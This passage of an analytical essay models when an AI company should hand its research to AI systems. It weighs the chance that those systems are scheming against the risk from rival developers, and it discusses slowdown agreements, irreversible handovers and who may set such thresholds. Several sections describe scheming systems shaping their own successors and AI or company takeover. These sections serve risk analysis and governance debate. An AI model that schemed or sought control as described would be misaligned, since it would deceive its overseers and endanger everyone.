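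The weight of 5/8 measures how much the worst case matters to the person in charge. It is not a probability of misalignment, so nobody can substitute it for q. The model also covers only a single decision and two extreme kinds of AI system. Its "nothing" option is always safe, but a company with a rival has no such option.

The idea still works when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose a partial handover has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe if the systems are scheming, because they control less, and a 10% chance if they are aligned, because the work goes more slowly. With w at 20% and the other numbers as before, a full handover is best if q is below about 8%, and a partial one is best if q is between 8% and 50%. Above 50%, the company should keep checking everything. At a q of 12%, the partial handover has a 12.4% chance of catastrophe, compared with 15.2% for the full one. The single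 threshold of 18% limited the company to a full handover or checking everything, which are both worse than a partial handover at that q. If w were 6%, the partial handover would never be worthwhile, because its chance of catastrophe is at least 10%.

### A company with an interest in a high estimate

The company that wants to hand its research to AI systems also estimates w. It may profit from moving fast, and its threshold rises as its rivals seem more reckless. Redwood Research considers the possibility that a company's leaders are themselves reckless. They might prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it first with no such risk. Such leaders could easily find reasons to think w was high.

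If two honest, careful companies each mistake the other for a reckless rival, both may hand research to AI systems early and so create the danger they feared from each other.

This doesn't show that w is low. A rival may really be reckless, and an estimate of w that is too low would also lead to deaths. But outsiders can check the company's decision without accepting its figure for w. If q is 12% and a and d have their invented values, trusting the systems is better only if w is above about 15%. People with no stake in the company can ask whether there is good evidence for a figure that high, which is easier than agreeing on an exact one. They would need to examine a, d and q too, since a company could just as easily understate how often its systems scheme.

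### Slowing down instead

The formula takes the rivals' behaviour as given, but governments or the companies themselves may be able to change it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario, meant as a recommendation and not a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the two countries would ban very rapid progress driven by automated AI research, verify that both were keeping to the deal, and publish what happens in the data centres that train the most advanced systems.

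Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues. Someone who put w at 50% for that reason could use the formula to defend a handover to systems that are probably scheming. Kokotajlo draws a different conclusion, which is consistent with the arithmetic if an agreement is possible. At a q of 12%, a handover would reduce the risk from 50% to 15%, but an agreement that lowered w to 6% by making checking safer would be better.

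An agreement may not happen, though. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), a business column, the scenario's writers put its chances at 3–15%. Suppose that w is 20% without an agreement and 6% with one, and that handing over now would rule one out. At a q of 12%, the company should keep checking only if the chance of an agreement is above about 34%. On these numbers, a company that could not affect that chance should not wait for an agreement.

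However, the leading company is unlikely to be so powerless, because it can show governments its evidence and offer to stop if others do. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most cooperative of his plans and 75% with almost no effort to prevent one. These are one researcher's guesses about whole strategies, some of which include a handover, so they are not values of w. But they suggest that improving the political situation may reduce the risk much more than choosing the right moment to trust the company's systems.

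The company could also stop making its systems more capable and let rivals overtake it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes how it might then put all its resources into safety research, give the results to whoever is ahead, and show governments by its sacrifice that it takes the danger seriously. One objection is that rivals might not use the research successfully, but Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this objection could be self-serving. They also doubt that chief executives would let their companies fall behind.

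Even with a slowdown, people would still have to decide whether to trust AI systems. In a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's writers says that people should mostly be handing off to AI systems by the end of the scenario, and admits that making the systems competent enough may be very difficult. Researchers could use the extra years to lower q and d before anyone had to decide.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

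The company can check its systems this month and still hand over next month, but if it hands over to a schemer, it may never get another choice, because the schemer would be designing its own successors. The formula leaves out this difference if w stands for the risk of checking indefinitely. The company should compare a handover today with the best plan that begins with more checking, and that plan may include a later handover.

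Suppose q is 12% today and another month's work on the systems' training would lower it to 8%. The risk from a handover would then fall from 15.2% to 11.8%. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that a rival causes a catastrophe during that month is below about 4%, even though q is already under the 18% threshold. If a second month would lower q only to 7%, the company should wait again only if the chance of a rival's catastrophe in that month is below about 1%. The right time to hand over therefore depends on how fast further work lowers q, as well as on how high q is now.

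Rivals can make irreversible mistakes too. If one releases a misaligned system that takes over, the careful company will have preserved nothing by waiting. The possibility of an irreversible mistake is therefore a reason to wait only while waiting achieves enough to justify the risk from rivals.

A company that hands research to AI systems can tolerate much more doubt about whether they are wise than about whether they are honest. Redwood Research hopes that early systems with good enough judgement would make their successors wiser and more aligned, so the first ones would not have to be perfect. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this would happen, but unsure how easy it would be to build early systems that good. A scheming system would have no reason to correct itself in this way.

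### Who may set a threshold for everyone

An AI company that hands its research to AI systems despite a 15% chance of catastrophe accepts that risk for everybody, unlike a patient who refuses a scan and risks his own life. Almost nobody outside the company will have agreed to the risk.

The company could reply that people are in danger whatever it does. If w is 20%, a handover lowers the risk to each of them, and most would presumably choose the lower risk. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without consent on similar grounds. But the doctor can't ask the patient, whereas a company with several months' lead has time to tell a government what it plans to do and why. Redwood Research expects that companies may instead want to deny that they are deferring to AI systems, because deferring sounds so alarming. Unlike the doctor, the company may also have helped create the danger by joining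 the race.

People outside the company may also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. The fictional developer in Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* aims only to minimise risks on the scale of a takeover by AI or by humans, even if this requires dangerous actions. By contrast, a company that counts only AI takeovers as catastrophes could treat a world under its own control as a success. This is plausible, since *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* lists taking over the world among the ways the leading company could stop its competitors after a handover. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) rejects a future in which AI or a small group of unelected people controls humanity, even if everyone is well off.

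If counting such a future as a catastrophe raises d from 5% to 15% and leaves the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls from 18% to about 7%, and a company with a q of 12% should keep checking. If a rival would seize control in the same way, w also rises and the threshold may not fall. The company's engineers may know more than anyone else about q, but they have no special authority to decide whether people would object to being ruled by the company.

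A government has a better claim to make that decision, at least for its own citizens. Redwood Research suggests that some group of people, perhaps part of the American government, should keep control of the systems, but leaves open which group. If the American government had control, people in other countries would have no vote, although a catastrophe would kill them too. An international agreement would represent more of them, but the company might lose its lead before one was reached.

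Kent's rule for physics experiments is that disinterested people should set the limit before anyone estimates the risk. The rule would be sensible here too, but any limit close to the ones he considered would forbid both the handover, at a 15% risk, and continued checking, at 20%. The company would still have to choose one, and the limit couldn't help it pick the less dangerous. The limit would still be useful to a government, which could see that neither option was acceptable and try to stop the race before the company had to choose.
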